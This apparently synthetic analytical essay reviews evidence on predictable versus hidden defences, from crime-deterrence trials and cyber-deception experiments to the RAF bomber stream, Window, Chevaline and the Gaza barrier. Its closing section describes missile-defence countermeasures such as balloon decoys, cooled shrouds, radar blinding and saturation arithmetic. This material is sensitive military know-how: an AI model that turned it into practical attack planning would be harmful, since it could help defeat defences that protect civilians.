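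Before 2010 the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan rarely checked drivers for alcohol. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial there, covering 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. Each station's chief first ranked the three best places in the area to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held every checkpoint at the top-ranked place and, as far as possible, on the best day of the week. Others moved their checkpoints among all three places on random days, which the researchers had drawn in advance. A control group ran no campaign. Checkpoints lasted from 7 to 10 in the evening, one to three times a week, and campaigns ran for one to three months.

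During the campaign and the 90 days after it, night-time accidents fell by 17% and night-time deaths by 25% in the areas with checkpoints, relative to the control areas. In the body of the paper, these figures are averages over all the stations that ran a campaign, although the abstract attributes them to the rotating checkpoints. At the stations with rotating checkpoints, accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%. The fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths, which are rarer.

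Arrests suggest that drivers were avoiding the fixed checkpoints. The more often police ran a fixed checkpoint, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there per night, but arrests at the rotating checkpoints did not decline in this way. Accidents did not fall much around the fixed checkpoints, so many drivers had probably changed route instead of staying sober.

Banerjee and colleagues model how drivers learn. Once a driver has met a first checkpoint, and so knows that a campaign has begun, the driver's estimate of the chance of meeting one on a given road is

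(α + k) / (α + β + n),

where n is the number of trips the driver has since made on that road, k is the number of checkpoints seen on them, and α and β describe the driver's initial belief. Large values of α and β mean a firm belief that changes slowly. To illustrate, a driver with α = β = 1 starts at 50%, and four trips without a checkpoint bring the estimate down to 17%. With α = β = 10 the same four trips bring it down only to 42%. The researchers estimated that drivers in Rajasthan had very weak initial beliefs about the most popular road, so they learned fast.

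They then used the model to simulate which campaign would work best. Given what drivers believed at the start, the best campaign would last about 100 days and cover all the roads, because drivers need to meet checkpoints on the less likely roads before they will believe that police check them. If drivers had correctly understood the police strategy from the beginning, the best campaign would last only 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the most popular road. The researchers considered announcing the campaign in some areas, but could not be sure that every driver would hear of it in time.

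The trial does not isolate the effect of unpredictability, because the rotating checkpoints differed from the fixed ones in covering three roads as well as in their timing. Drivers may have stopped driving drunk because they couldn't guess where the police would be, or because no good route remained. The accident records also do not show whether drink was involved, and stations skipped many of the scheduled checkpoints, although counting skipped nights as nights with no arrests did little to change the pattern of arrests.

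A trial in Chile comes closer to isolating predictability, because the researchers varied the day of the inspections while keeping the weekly number constant. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries service in 2015 to assign inspections at random among 106 circuits, which are groups of vendors who move together between street markets on set days of the week. Inspectors visited 39 circuits on a regular timetable and 44 on an irregular one, and the other 23 were assigned none. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent "mystery shoppers" to pose as customers and ask for hake.

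Unpredictable inspections cut the share of stalls where a shopper could buy hake by 19 percentage points relative to control markets. Predictable inspections cut it by 6 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two is significant (p = 0.036). Unpredictable inspections cost more because inspectors had to be on call, but they cost less per fish saved ($4.51 against $13.11).

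Vendors adapted in two ways. Some kept selling where they did not expect a visit, and the same vendor sold more hake at markets and on weekdays that inspectors had not visited. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the fisheries service chose which market in a circuit to inspect. Others hid the hake in a cooler behind the price board, or put it on ice and claimed that they had caught it legally in August. Inspectors tended to let "frozen" fish pass. After the fourth inspection, almost every vendor who still sold hake was hiding it or putting it on ice. The shoppers found neither method in control markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one.

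These methods are countermeasures to the inspectors' capability, and vendors learned them from the inspections themselves. In the paper's model, a vendor gains v from selling and expects a visit with probability θ. The fine is Ω. Hiding the fish costs c and avoids the fine with probability g, which rises with every inspection the vendor has been through. The expected gains are

selling openly: v − θΩ

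selling hidden fish: v − θΩ(1 − g) − c.

With v = 1, θ = 0.1, and the paper's simulation values of 18 for the fine and 0.1 for the cost of hiding, a vendor who sells openly loses 0.8 on average. A vendor who hides the fish badly loses slightly more. If hiding works 70% of the time, the most the simulations allow, selling hidden fish gains 0.36. So another inspection may frighten the vendor by raising θ, but it also raises g by teaching the vendor how to hide.

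This could explain why more inspections did not work better. Two visits a week reduced hake sales by 7 points and one visit a week by 16, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The simulations suggest that frequent inspections do worse at first and better once vendors have nothing more to learn. The one-month trial was too short to check this. The shoppers also could not measure how much hake each stall sold or see whether vendors bribed anyone.

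### Visible guards, hidden trackers and displacement

The Rajasthan and Chile trials show offenders exploiting a defence they could predict. But an entirely predictable defence can still deter if it has no gaps in the places it covers. In July 1994 a bomb attack hit the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, and the authorities put police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions around the clock. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) uses this deployment to study how police affect ordinary crime. The government had chosen the locations because of terrorism, not car theft, which avoided the usual problem that police are sent where crime is high.

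Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared the locations of car thefts in three neighbourhoods before and after the police arrived. Thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks, but there was no appreciable change outside the narrow area where the police stood. Thieves could see which blocks had no officer, so the guards did not protect cars a few streets away.

Those thefts may even have moved there through *displacement*, in which a defence at one place pushes crime to another. A re-examination of the Buenos Aires data, also titled *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2013), reports evidence consistent with displacement, though with reservations. If thieves went elsewhere, a comparison with unguarded blocks would overstate how many thefts the police prevented, because it would count thefts that moved as thefts that never happened.

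Putting more police on the street does not always reduce crime this much. A Cato Institute publication describes a policy that raised patrols in selected areas for exactly seven days. The study found no corresponding fall in crime, and its estimates rule out an effect half as large as the one in Buenos Aires, relative to the increase in policing. A week of extra patrols is much harder to notice than an officer who stands at the same door day and night, and a defence cannot deter offenders who never notice it. The study does not establish that this explains the difference.

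Evidence on displacement from other studies is mixed. Banerjee and colleagues cite a trial in Bogotá that found signs of property crime moving away from streets with extra patrols, but little movement of violent crime. They also cite studies in which crime fell near a heavily policed area. After the campaign in their own trial, police held one last checkpoint at the second-ranked place in each area. In areas with fixed checkpoints, where police had never held one at that place, they caught 32% fewer drunk drivers than in the control areas. Drivers who met the police on the main road may have concluded that the next road was risky too. The effect wore off after 39 days, and only 109 stations held this last checkpoint.

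In Chile, uninspected hake vendors near the inspected markets or connected to them did not sell more than other uninspected vendors, so these estimates show no sign that the inspections displaced sales, but they are imprecise. Some vendors within 10 kilometres began to hide or freeze their fish, so news of the inspections and the countermeasures had probably spread.

Displacement depends partly on whether offenders can tell a defended target from an undefended one, as Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt point out in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. A fence or a deadbolt may send a burglar to a neighbour without one. If the precaution is invisible, criminals do not know whom to avoid, so the neighbour may benefit too.

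Ayres and Levitt studied LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car so that police can find it after a theft. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one, so fitting it does not make that particular car less likely to be stolen. But when some owners in a city have LoJack, stealing any car there becomes riskier. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the study, reports in its summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, that auto theft fell by 50% in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Ayres and Levitt found that LoJack's presence was associated with sharp falls in auto theft in central cities and smaller falls in the rest of the state. Rates of other crimes did not change appreciably, which makes a general improvement in policing a less likely explanation.

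LoJack reached different cities in different years, starting with Massachusetts in 1986. The dates were not randomly assigned, so the raw declines in the three cities could include the effects of other changes. Hiding the device also means that too few people buy it, because owners receive less than a tenth of the benefit by Ayres and Levitt's estimate. With a visible lock, by contrast, part of the owner's gain may be a neighbour's loss.

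### Telling attackers about decoys

Thieves knew that LoJack existed but not which cars had it. An experiment in network security varied this kind of knowledge directly. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the work of 123 professional penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their networks and find weaknesses. Each tester spent a day alone attacking a copy of the same simulated network of 50 real computers.

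For about half of the testers, the network also contained 50 decoys. A decoy responded to scans almost exactly as a real computer would, but every attempt to break into it failed. The researchers also told some testers, whether or not their network had decoys, that there might be deception on it, but didn't say what form it took or where it was. They randomly assigned each tester to one of the four combinations.

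| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful break-ins reported, average per tester | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real computers, average per tester | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| EternalBlue success messages on screen, group total | 235 | 95 | 93 | 107 |
| EternalBlue failure messages on screen, group total | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |

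The researchers had left several machines open to EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows file sharing. Testers who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successful break-ins than those who did not. (The paper gives a combined average of 1.4 for the two groups with decoys, which cannot be right if their separate averages are 2.3 and 1.9.) Six of the testers who faced decoys left evidence of having copied valuable files, compared with 13 of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. *The Moonraker Study*, an earlier controlled experiment by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, also found that deception could stop participants from completing a data-theft task.

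The warning did not help the testers get past the decoys. Testers who were warned aimed a common attack tool at twice as many decoys as those who were not, 3.4 on average against 1.7. They also touched their first decoy sooner, after 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned testers went looking for the deception. One of these testers wrote afterwards, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". The unwarned group saw almost three times as many failure messages as any other group, perhaps because its members blamed themselves or their tools and tried again. However, the differences in message counts were not statistically significant.

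The evidence is mixed on whether a defender can warn of decoys without deploying any. Testers who got a false warning reported fewer break-ins than those who got no warning (4.8 against 8.4), but they attacked real computers with EternalBlue about equally often. The paper does not report a significant difference between these two groups on either measure. It also tests many outcomes and omits most of the non-significant comparisons for lack of space, so some of the significant ones may be due to chance. Real intruders might respond to the same warning more cautiously than testers, because touching a decoy could expose them, while a tester loses only a few minutes.

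A more specific warning might work differently. In a pilot study, telling participants to expect decoys slowed their first moves. None of the warnings revealed which computers were decoys. An attacker who knew that could have ignored the decoys, making the defence useless.

### What the attackers knew

Attackers in these studies could know that a defence existed, where it was, or when it would operate. Letting them know that it existed seems to have done the defender little harm. LoJack could deter thieves only because they had heard of it, and warned testers did no better against decoys than unwarned ones. In the Rajasthan simulations, the police could finish sooner if drivers understood the campaign. This fits the game models' distinction between a public policy and a secret placement.

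Whether to hide a defence's location depends on what the defender wants to protect. Police in Buenos Aires guarded their own blocks, and visible officers protected those blocks well. A government that wants fewer car thefts across the whole city gains less from visible officers if thieves move a few streets away, and hidden devices serve it better. A country defending one irreplaceable reactor needs to protect a single place, as the police did, while a country with oil plants spread over a desert is closer to the government trying to protect a whole city.

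The Chilean trial gives the best evidence on schedules, because the Rajasthan trial changed both the timing and the number of roads. But predictability is a weakness only if the defence leaves some times or directions uncovered. The police in Buenos Aires were predictable, but they were there all night, so knowing their schedule didn't help thieves. Knowing that a radar always faces east does help an attacker, who can approach from the north.

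Armed forces resemble these offenders in some ways. Drivers and vendors found the gaps in a new defence within weeks just by encountering it, and an air force with satellites and reconnaissance aircraft should be able to learn at least as fast. Vendors also changed how they hid the fish as well as when they sold it, and attackers can similarly use weapons that fly low or carry decoys.

The deterrence results are harder to apply outside these settings. A drunk driver can stay at home, and a fish vendor can sell pomfret, which is legal, as many vendors in Chile did. A state that has decided to destroy a particular reactor has no such alternative. The Buenos Aires study can't settle whether police deter determined attackers, because the government posted the police to stop bombers and the study measured their effect on car thieves. Drivers and vendors also act separately, so none of the trials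 includes anything like a saturation attack.

The penetration testers are closer to a military attacker in skill and persistence, but they risked nothing by being caught. Missile defence also needs a higher success rate than market inspections to be useful. Inspections are worthwhile if they persuade one vendor in five to stop selling hake, but stopping one warhead in five does not save a city.

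## Past campaigns planned against a known defence

Armed forces write their plans down, so for some past campaigns historians can follow what an attacker learned about a defence, what it changed as a result, and how long the advantage lasted. The British bombing of Germany is one of the best documented of these campaigns.

### The bomber stream

The Royal Air Force (RAF) turned to night bombing in 1940, after losing up to half its aircraft on some daylight raids. To stop the night bombers, General Josef Kammhuber set up a line of control zones, or boxes, between Denmark and Paris, each about 20 miles wide. In each box, a long-range radar warned of approaching bombers. One short-range Würzburg radar then tracked a single bomber while another tracked a German fighter. A controller watched the two aircraft as coloured dots on a screen and directed the fighter to a point about a mile behind the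 bomber. A fighter that reached the edge of its box without attacking had to turn back and wait for another target. The system suited the RAF's tactics at the time, because British bombers crossed the line one at a time over several hours.

British intelligence took months to work out the system, according to *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of the Government of Canada's official air-force history. In February 1942 commandos raided Bruneval, on the French coast, and brought back a nearly complete Würzburg radar. Analysts found other sets near fighter bases, photographed the sites and listened to how the Germans responded to probing flights. By May they knew that each controller handled only one interception at a time and that fighters rarely flew beyond the range of their ground radars. From this they deduced the size, shape and boundaries of the boxes. Bomber Command's casualty figures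 were consistent with this, since the Germans usually did better against scattered raids.

The weakness was in the defence's capability, and attackers could exploit it by sending their bombers through a box in less time. If each interception takes ten minutes, the controller can attempt 42 when the bombers cross over seven hours, but only nine when they all cross within 90 minutes, however many bombers there are.

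Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, decided to send his aircraft through the same few boxes in a compact stream. A new radio aid called Gee helped crews keep to a common route and timetable. On the night of 30 May 1942 he sent 1,047 aircraft to Cologne, many with crews from training units, in an attack planned to last 90 minutes. The stream crossed only eight boxes. Controllers managed 25 interceptions, while hundreds of German pilots and radar operators had nothing to do.

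The RAF lost 41 aircraft, or 3.9% of those sent. The loss rate fell from 4.8% in the opening wave to 4.1% and then 1.9% in the later waves, according to O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*. The bomber stream was not the only cause of that fall. Anti-aircraft guns probably shot down more of the bombers than fighters did, and the guns at Cologne were also overwhelmed by the end. The overall loss rate was slightly higher than on earlier raids against the city, though lower than usual for a clear, moonlit night.

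Kammhuber's answer was more boxes. He had already asked for 600 more Würzburgs and 150,000 more ground staff to cover the whole of Germany with them, but his superiors had refused. He did get a radar that fighters could carry. To investigate it, the British sent a Wellington bomber full of receivers along with a raid. Its crew recorded a faint signal that grew stronger until a night fighter attacked them, and they had to ditch off Dover.

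Bomber Command's average loss rate rose from 3.7% between February and May 1942 to 4.5% between August and December. By then the Germans were also jamming Gee. These figures can't show how much the bomber stream helped, because German fighters got new radar in the same months and losses might have been higher without the stream.

### Window

Britain already had a better countermeasure that it was not using. "Window", bundles of metallised strips, filled radar screens with false echoes. The Chiefs of Staff approved its use in April 1942 but withdrew permission after Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that German bombers could copy it and blind Britain's night fighters.

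German experts had the same worry. *Düppel considerations* (Düppel was the German word for Window) dates a conference on countering it to January 1942. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, was so alarmed by the test results that he banned further experiments, even on countermeasures, in case the British heard of them. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* notes that each side held back for fear of giving the other the idea.

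Britain did not keep its secret well. Window became common gossip in the RAF and inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. Officials tried to repair the damage by spreading a rumour that the trials had failed. In October 1942 an intelligence report said the Germans certainly understood the principle, so by then secrecy could hide little more than when Britain would first use Window.

A comparison of what each side would gain if both used Window eventually settled the argument. Between 1 April and 14 July 1943, Britain lost 858 bombers, while the Germans lost about 27 over Britain. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, estimated that Window might have saved 230 British bombers and 16 German ones in that period. Churchill took responsibility for the decision, and the RAF first dropped Window over Hamburg, about sixteen months after the original decision to use it.

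| Night in 1943 | Aircraft sent to Hamburg | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 791 | 1.5% |
| 27 July | 787 | 2.2% |
| 29 July | 777 | 3.6% |
| 2 August | 740 | 4.1% |

The RAF lost 6.1% of its aircraft in the last six heavy raids on Hamburg before it began using Window, strips of foil dropped to confuse German radar. At that rate it would have lost about 48 bombers on the first night with Window, but it lost 12. German controllers could not tell bombers from foil, and searchlights swung aimlessly. The raids that began that night killed tens of thousands of people in the city.

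Losses rose with each raid, partly because the Germans were adapting, though thunderstorms also made the last night dangerous and losses had tended to climb during repeated attacks on Essen too. By the second Hamburg raid, controllers had stopped guiding fighters to individual bombers. They broadcast a running commentary on the course and height of the whole stream, which the cloud of foil helped to mark, and pilots searched for themselves. Other fighters hunted over the burning target, where bombers stood out against the fires. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* quotes a German radar operator whose crew first tried this over Berlin and saw about twenty bombers in a short time.

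On 31 August the RAF lost 47 of the 622 aircraft it sent to Berlin, or 7.6%. Three nights later it sent only Lancasters, its best heavy bombers, and a few Mosquitoes. It lost 6.3%, and Harris put off further attacks on the city until winter. The advantage had therefore lasted less than six weeks over Berlin. From late July to mid-November the RAF lost 4.1% of the aircraft it sent to all German targets, compared with 4.7% in the preceding campaign against the Ruhr, even though many of the later targets lay deeper inside Germany.

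By early 1944 most German night fighters had a new radar on a wavelength that Window did not affect. Some also had receivers that homed on the bombers' own radar, so British crews revealed their positions when they used it. Average losses reached 6.3% in January. On 30 March, on the way to Nuremberg, the RAF lost 95 of 795 aircraft, or 11.9%. According to RAF studies that O'Dell cites, a bomber force became ineffective if losses exceeded 7% over three months. The bomber stream had worked because each controller could handle only one target. Once fighters were free to roam, they could follow the stream and attack one bomber after another.

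Window stayed useful for longer against guns than against fighters. On 24 March 1944 strong winds scattered both the foil and the bomber stream, and radar-guided guns shot down 50 of the 72 bombers lost. The British did exploit a gap at Hamburg before the Germans closed it, but the advantage lasted weeks against the fighters and months against the guns. Window also unintentionally helped the Germans by pushing them to abandon a rigid system that the British understood.

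### Moscow's interceptors and the replies to them

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to ring Moscow with nuclear-armed interceptors. It could not hide the launch sites and huge radars from American satellites, and in November 1964 the army drove one of the missiles, which NATO named Galosh, through Red Square in its canister. The system ended up with 64 launchers, so planners in Washington or London could set an upper limit on the number of targets it could engage.

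The United States responded by putting more warheads on each missile. The Polaris A-3, a submarine-launched missile, released three warheads over a single target. Its successor, Poseidon, entered service in 1971 and typically carried about ten, which could go to separate targets. If the Soviet defenders fired two interceptors at each warhead, the Moscow system's 64 launchers could engage 32 warheads. Four Poseidon missiles would carry about 40, and one submarine carried 16 missiles. American planners also wanted multiple warheads so that they could cover more targets in the Soviet Union.

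Britain had a harder problem because it could count on having only one submarine at sea, with 16 Polaris missiles, and wanted to be able to destroy Moscow without American help. The three warheads from each missile flew close enough together for one nuclear burst to disable them all, so the submarine might present only 16 targets to 64 interceptors. The secret Chevaline programme replaced one warhead on each missile with decoys that would be hard to tell from warheads on radar, and hardened the other two warheads against nuclear bursts. The submarine would then deliver fewer warheads, but the defence would face far more objects than it had interceptors.

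In 1972, officials expected Chevaline to cost about £175 million. By January 1980, when the government disclosed the programme to Parliament, the figure was about £1 billion, partly because of inflation. Ministers had kept the programme secret to hide it from Moscow, but this also kept Parliament from questioning its cost. Members of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, later objected that they had not been told about so large a project.

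The case suggests that an attacker can design around a defence whose interceptors it can count. But it also shows that a visible defence can make an attack much more expensive, at least for a small nuclear power. The Soviet Union later rebuilt the system with a faster, short-range interceptor behind the long-range one. Nobody knows whether Chevaline would have worked against either version.

### The Tallinn Line and the ABM Treaty

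American analysts were less successful with another Soviet network. In the early 1960s satellites photographed new missile sites across the north-west of the Soviet Union, some of them near Tallinn in Estonia. Analysts could see the sites but disagreed about their purpose. Some military analysts feared the start of a nationwide missile defence. Others thought the missiles were meant to shoot down high-flying bombers, and that the radars at the sites could not follow incoming warheads well enough on their own. By the late 1960s most American intelligence officials had come to accept the bomber explanation, which was correct. NATO called the missile the SA-5.

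By then the fear had affected American plans. In early 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked Congress for money to deploy Poseidon, partly as insurance against a large Soviet missile defence. The Soviet Union faced more warheads in part because of a capability it did not have. It might have been better off if it had been able to prove what the sites could not do. The four premises assume that an attacker who looks at a defence will learn something true, but photographs show posture much more readily than capability.

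The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty dealt with this problem by limiting things that satellites could see. It allowed each country two missile-defence sites, which a 1974 protocol cut to one, with no more than 100 launchers at each. It banned mobile systems, whose numbers would have been hard to check. It paid special attention to large radars, because they take years to build and a country could not quickly extend its defences without them. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards.

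Each side was to check the other using "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and neither was to interfere with these or impede them through deliberate concealment. Another article, addressing the worry about Tallinn, banned upgrading anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down strategic warheads or testing them for that role. The treaty let each side check the scale and location of the other's defence but did not require either to publish how its interceptors worked.

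In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the border it faced. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, but admitted in 1989 that it violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and later dismantled it. Satellites could therefore detect a serious violation years before it changed the military balance. The two countries had limited each other's defences partly to remove a reason for building more offensive missiles, but both kept adding warheads to the missiles they had. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

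### The Bekaa Valley and the Gaza barrier

In the 1973 war Israel lost about a hundred aircraft, mostly to ground-based missiles and guns. Eight years later Syria moved SA-6 anti-aircraft batteries into the Bekaa Valley in Lebanon. Israel had more than a year to study them, and used drones to photograph them and help record their radar signals. The batteries were mobile, but the Syrians seldom moved them.

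On 9 June 1982 Israel sent decoy drones over the valley. Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired at the drones, which revealed where the batteries were and used up missiles that were ready to launch. Israeli forces then attacked with radar-homing missiles, artillery and bombs. By Israel's count they destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries that day without losing an aircraft to them. Israel also destroyed several of the replacements Syria sent in. In 1983 the Soviet Union supplied Syria with the SA-5, the missile of the Tallinn Line, and Soviet crews to operate it. Most of what is public about the planning comes from Israeli participants and foreign military studies, so the evidence is thinner than that in the British archives on 1942. It is still consistent with the game models, in which a mobile defence loses its advantage when it stays put.

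The barrier around Gaza, which Israel finished in 2021, combined a high fence with an underground wall, sensors, cameras and remote-controlled guns. Hamas could watch it every day. On 7 October 2023 its drones dropped explosives on cameras, communication towers and the remote-controlled guns, while rocket fire sent soldiers into shelters. Fighters then broke through with explosives and bulldozers. The Israeli army reported in February 2025, in a summary of its own inquiries, that more than 5,000 people crossed in three waves. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

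The Israeli army had prepared for small raids at a few points. It kept few troops on the border that morning, relying on the barrier to delay attackers and on intelligence to warn of anything larger. Hamas planned a saturation attack, with far more breaches than those troops could reach. The barrier was too big to hide, so secrecy about it would have achieved little, but Israel could have changed its policy of keeping so few troops there.

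Israel could also have seen the attack coming. The army had obtained a Hamas plan for such an assault, known as Jericho Wall, and judged it beyond the group's abilities. In 2025 a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the inquiries and treated the handling of that plan as a central failure. The inquiries examined the army, not the decisions of ministers. They suggest that Hamas needed its knowledge of the barrier to carry out the attack, but that this knowledge would not have been enough if Israel had acted on the information it had. Afterwards Israel put many more soldiers on the border and cleared a wide zone inside Gaza.

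### When states show what they have

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long attach two conditions to revealing a secret capability during a long peacetime rivalry: the capability could be duplicated, and the adversary may be unable to respond. The first presumably matters because losing a capability does less harm when it can be replaced. The Saltzman Institute's *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* defines Green and Long's subject as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective.

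That definition leaves out about half of the cases above. The Moscow launchers and the Gaza barrier did not depend on secrecy, and their owners could hardly have hidden them. Both sides could copy and counter Window, and both hid it, which fits the theory. But it is a weak test, because neither country had anything to gain politically by announcing it during the war.

Chevaline is a better test. Britain wanted Moscow to believe that British missiles would get through, yet for most of the 1970s it hid the programme meant to ensure this. The Soviet Union could respond, so the theory would predict concealment. In 1980 ministers revealed the programme and its cost but not how the decoys worked. Domestic politics strongly influenced the timing, as the government was preparing to choose a successor to Polaris, and the two conditions do not account for that.

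Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, accepts most of Green and Long's argument but objects that under extreme secrecy, crews cannot practise realistically with a weapon that nobody may see. The history of Window offers some support for this objection. In April 1943, a year after Window was first approved, an RAF conference learned that factories had made too little foil and cut it to the wrong size, and that an automatic launcher was eighteen months away. Neglect could explain these problems as well as secrecy does. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss another risk, that a technology will spread once others know of it. This risk kept Window out of use.

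A state may also reveal a weapon to mislead a rival. Mahnken proposes in *Selective Disclosure* that disclosure can push a rival into spending money on countermeasures to something it only partly understands. The Tallinn Line had roughly this effect by accident. The outcome should worry anyone who wants to repeat it deliberately, because the United States spent the money on warheads that could reach Soviet cities whether or not the missile defence existed.

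### Attacks that never happened

These defences are all well known because somebody attacked them or spent heavily preparing to. A defence that deters an enemy leaves no raid to study, and often no documents. Collecting famous failures will therefore make defences that attackers can see look worse than they are.

British records contain some evidence of deterrence that a list of successful raids would miss. In March 1942, after several poor raids on Essen, Harris looked for an easier target than the heavily defended Ruhr. He chose Lübeck, an old port with timbered houses, partly because it was lightly defended, and 234 aircraft destroyed 1,425 buildings there. The Ruhr's guns had protected it for a time by diverting the attack to Lübeck, much as the police in Buenos Aires may have moved car thieves a few streets away. Later, losses to night fighters forced Harris to withdraw about a third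 of his heavy bombers, the Stirlings and older Halifaxes, from raids on Germany.

Even this kind of evidence is missing for nuclear defences. No country has fired a missile at Moscow, but the Soviet ability to retaliate is enough to explain that, so the record cannot show whether the interceptors also helped prevent an attack.

Whether a defence appears to have worked can also depend on when it is assessed. The Syrian batteries stood in the Bekaa for over a year before Israel struck them in June 1982, and a study written that May might have listed them as a successful deterrent. A study written in September 2023 could have listed the barrier around Gaza as one too, a month before Hamas breached it.

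## Engineering studies of missile defence and its countermeasures

Nobody has fired a nuclear-armed missile at a defended country, so physicists and engineers have had to calculate how effective a defence against one would be. They work out what the defender's sensors and interceptors could do, and then what an attacker who had studied them would change. Many of these studies use only public information, so they also give some idea of how much a foreign government could learn about a missile defence without spying.

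### From launch to collision

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from North Korea would reach Boston in about 40 minutes. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides such a flight into three phases. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes for most current missiles, the rocket engines burn and give off a bright plume. In the midcourse phase the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, along with the spent rocket stage and other debris. In the terminal phase, which takes less than a minute, the warhead falls through the atmosphere from a height of about 100 km.

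Where a defender must put its interceptors depends largely on the phase of flight in which it tries to hit the missile. To hit a missile during boost, an interceptor based on land, at sea or in the air usually has to start within about 500 km of the intercept point and leave less than a minute after sensors detect the launch. A terminal interceptor has to be close to the missile's target and can protect only a small area, such as one city. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the only system that now defends the continental United States against ICBMs, is therefore designed to intercept missiles during the long middle phase. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California.

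GMD destroys a warhead by crashing into it, a method called *hit-to-kill*. Infrared satellites and forward radars detect the launch within a minute. Larger radars then follow the missile and everything it releases, and the control centre predicts where those objects will be. An interceptor rocket accelerates a kill vehicle, about 1.4 metres long, to some 7 km a second towards the predicted position. The kill vehicle's infrared sensor detects the objects' heat, and its computer compares them with stored information about how the warhead should look. The objects appear as points of light about a minute before impact, and the sensor cannot resolve their shapes until the last few seconds. By then the kill vehicle must have chosen one and steered into its path.

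### What the attacker needs to know

Eleven physicists and engineers, brought together by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the classic account of how to defeat such a system, *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000). It analysed the national defence then under development, from which GMD grew. It examined three countermeasures in detail, each of which depends on different facts about the defence.

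Balloon decoys are useful against defences that intercept warheads in space, where there is no air to slow a light object and an empty balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can put the warhead inside one balloon and release many empty ones with it. This technique, called *anti-simulation*, makes the warhead look like a decoy, which is easier than making a decoy look like a warhead. The attacker needs to know that the defence uses both radar and infrared sensors, since the balloons have to mislead both. The same balloons would be of little use against a Patriot missile, which intercepts inside the atmosphere, where air slows light decoys more than it slows the warhead.

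A cooled shroud around the warhead works only against the kill vehicle's infrared sensor. Radars on the ground may still track the warhead, but the kill vehicle cannot find it and steer into it. An attacker would have much less reason to use a shroud against a kill vehicle that homed by radar. The third countermeasure, splitting a chemical or biological payload into many small warheads, requires almost no knowledge of the defence. Sessler and colleagues point out that an attacker would have a strong incentive to do this even if there were no defence.

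To route weapons around a defence, an attacker must know what the defence covers. GMD's sensors and interceptors lie along the northerly paths that ICBMs from North Korea would take. The American Physical Society's panel lists weapons that could avoid those paths or stay below them, including missiles that go part of the way round the earth in orbit, cruise missiles, and short-range missiles fired from ships off the American coast. The attackers of Abqaiq used the same countermeasure on a smaller scale.

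An attacker has to know where the radars are to attack them directly. GMD relies on a few large radars with little redundancy, and shorter-range missiles can reach its two forward radars in Japan. A nuclear explosion at high altitude could also blind radars without hitting them. The effect is worst at low frequencies, so the attacker would want to know which frequencies each radar uses, and the panel's report gives them.

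An attacker can design these countermeasures without blueprints, using a few basic facts about the defence, such as the height of interception, the kind of sensor and the position of the radars. The defender settles these early and cannot change them quickly. Finer details, such as how the computer ranks the points of light, would help an attacker design a convincing decoy. Anti-simulation reduces the need for such details, because the attacker controls how both the warhead and the decoys look.

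### A saturation example

Saturation depends on the number of interceptors. Suppose the defender has 44, the present stock, and fires four at every warhead. (The American Physical Society gives a figure of four or five for each object that might be a warhead.) Suppose also that each interceptor has a 55% chance of hitting, independently of the others. That matches GMD's record of 11 successes in 20 tests since 1999, although those tests were easier than a real attack would be.

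A warhead survives four interceptors with probability

(1 − 0.55)⁴ = 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.041.

The stock is enough to engage 44 / 4 = 11 warheads. If the attacker sends n of them, the expected number that get through is

0.041n when n is 11 or less, and

0.45 + (n − 11) when n is more than 11.

| Warheads sent | Expected to get through, stock of 44 | Expected to get through, stock of 88 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
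| 11 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 23 | 12.45 | 1.90 |

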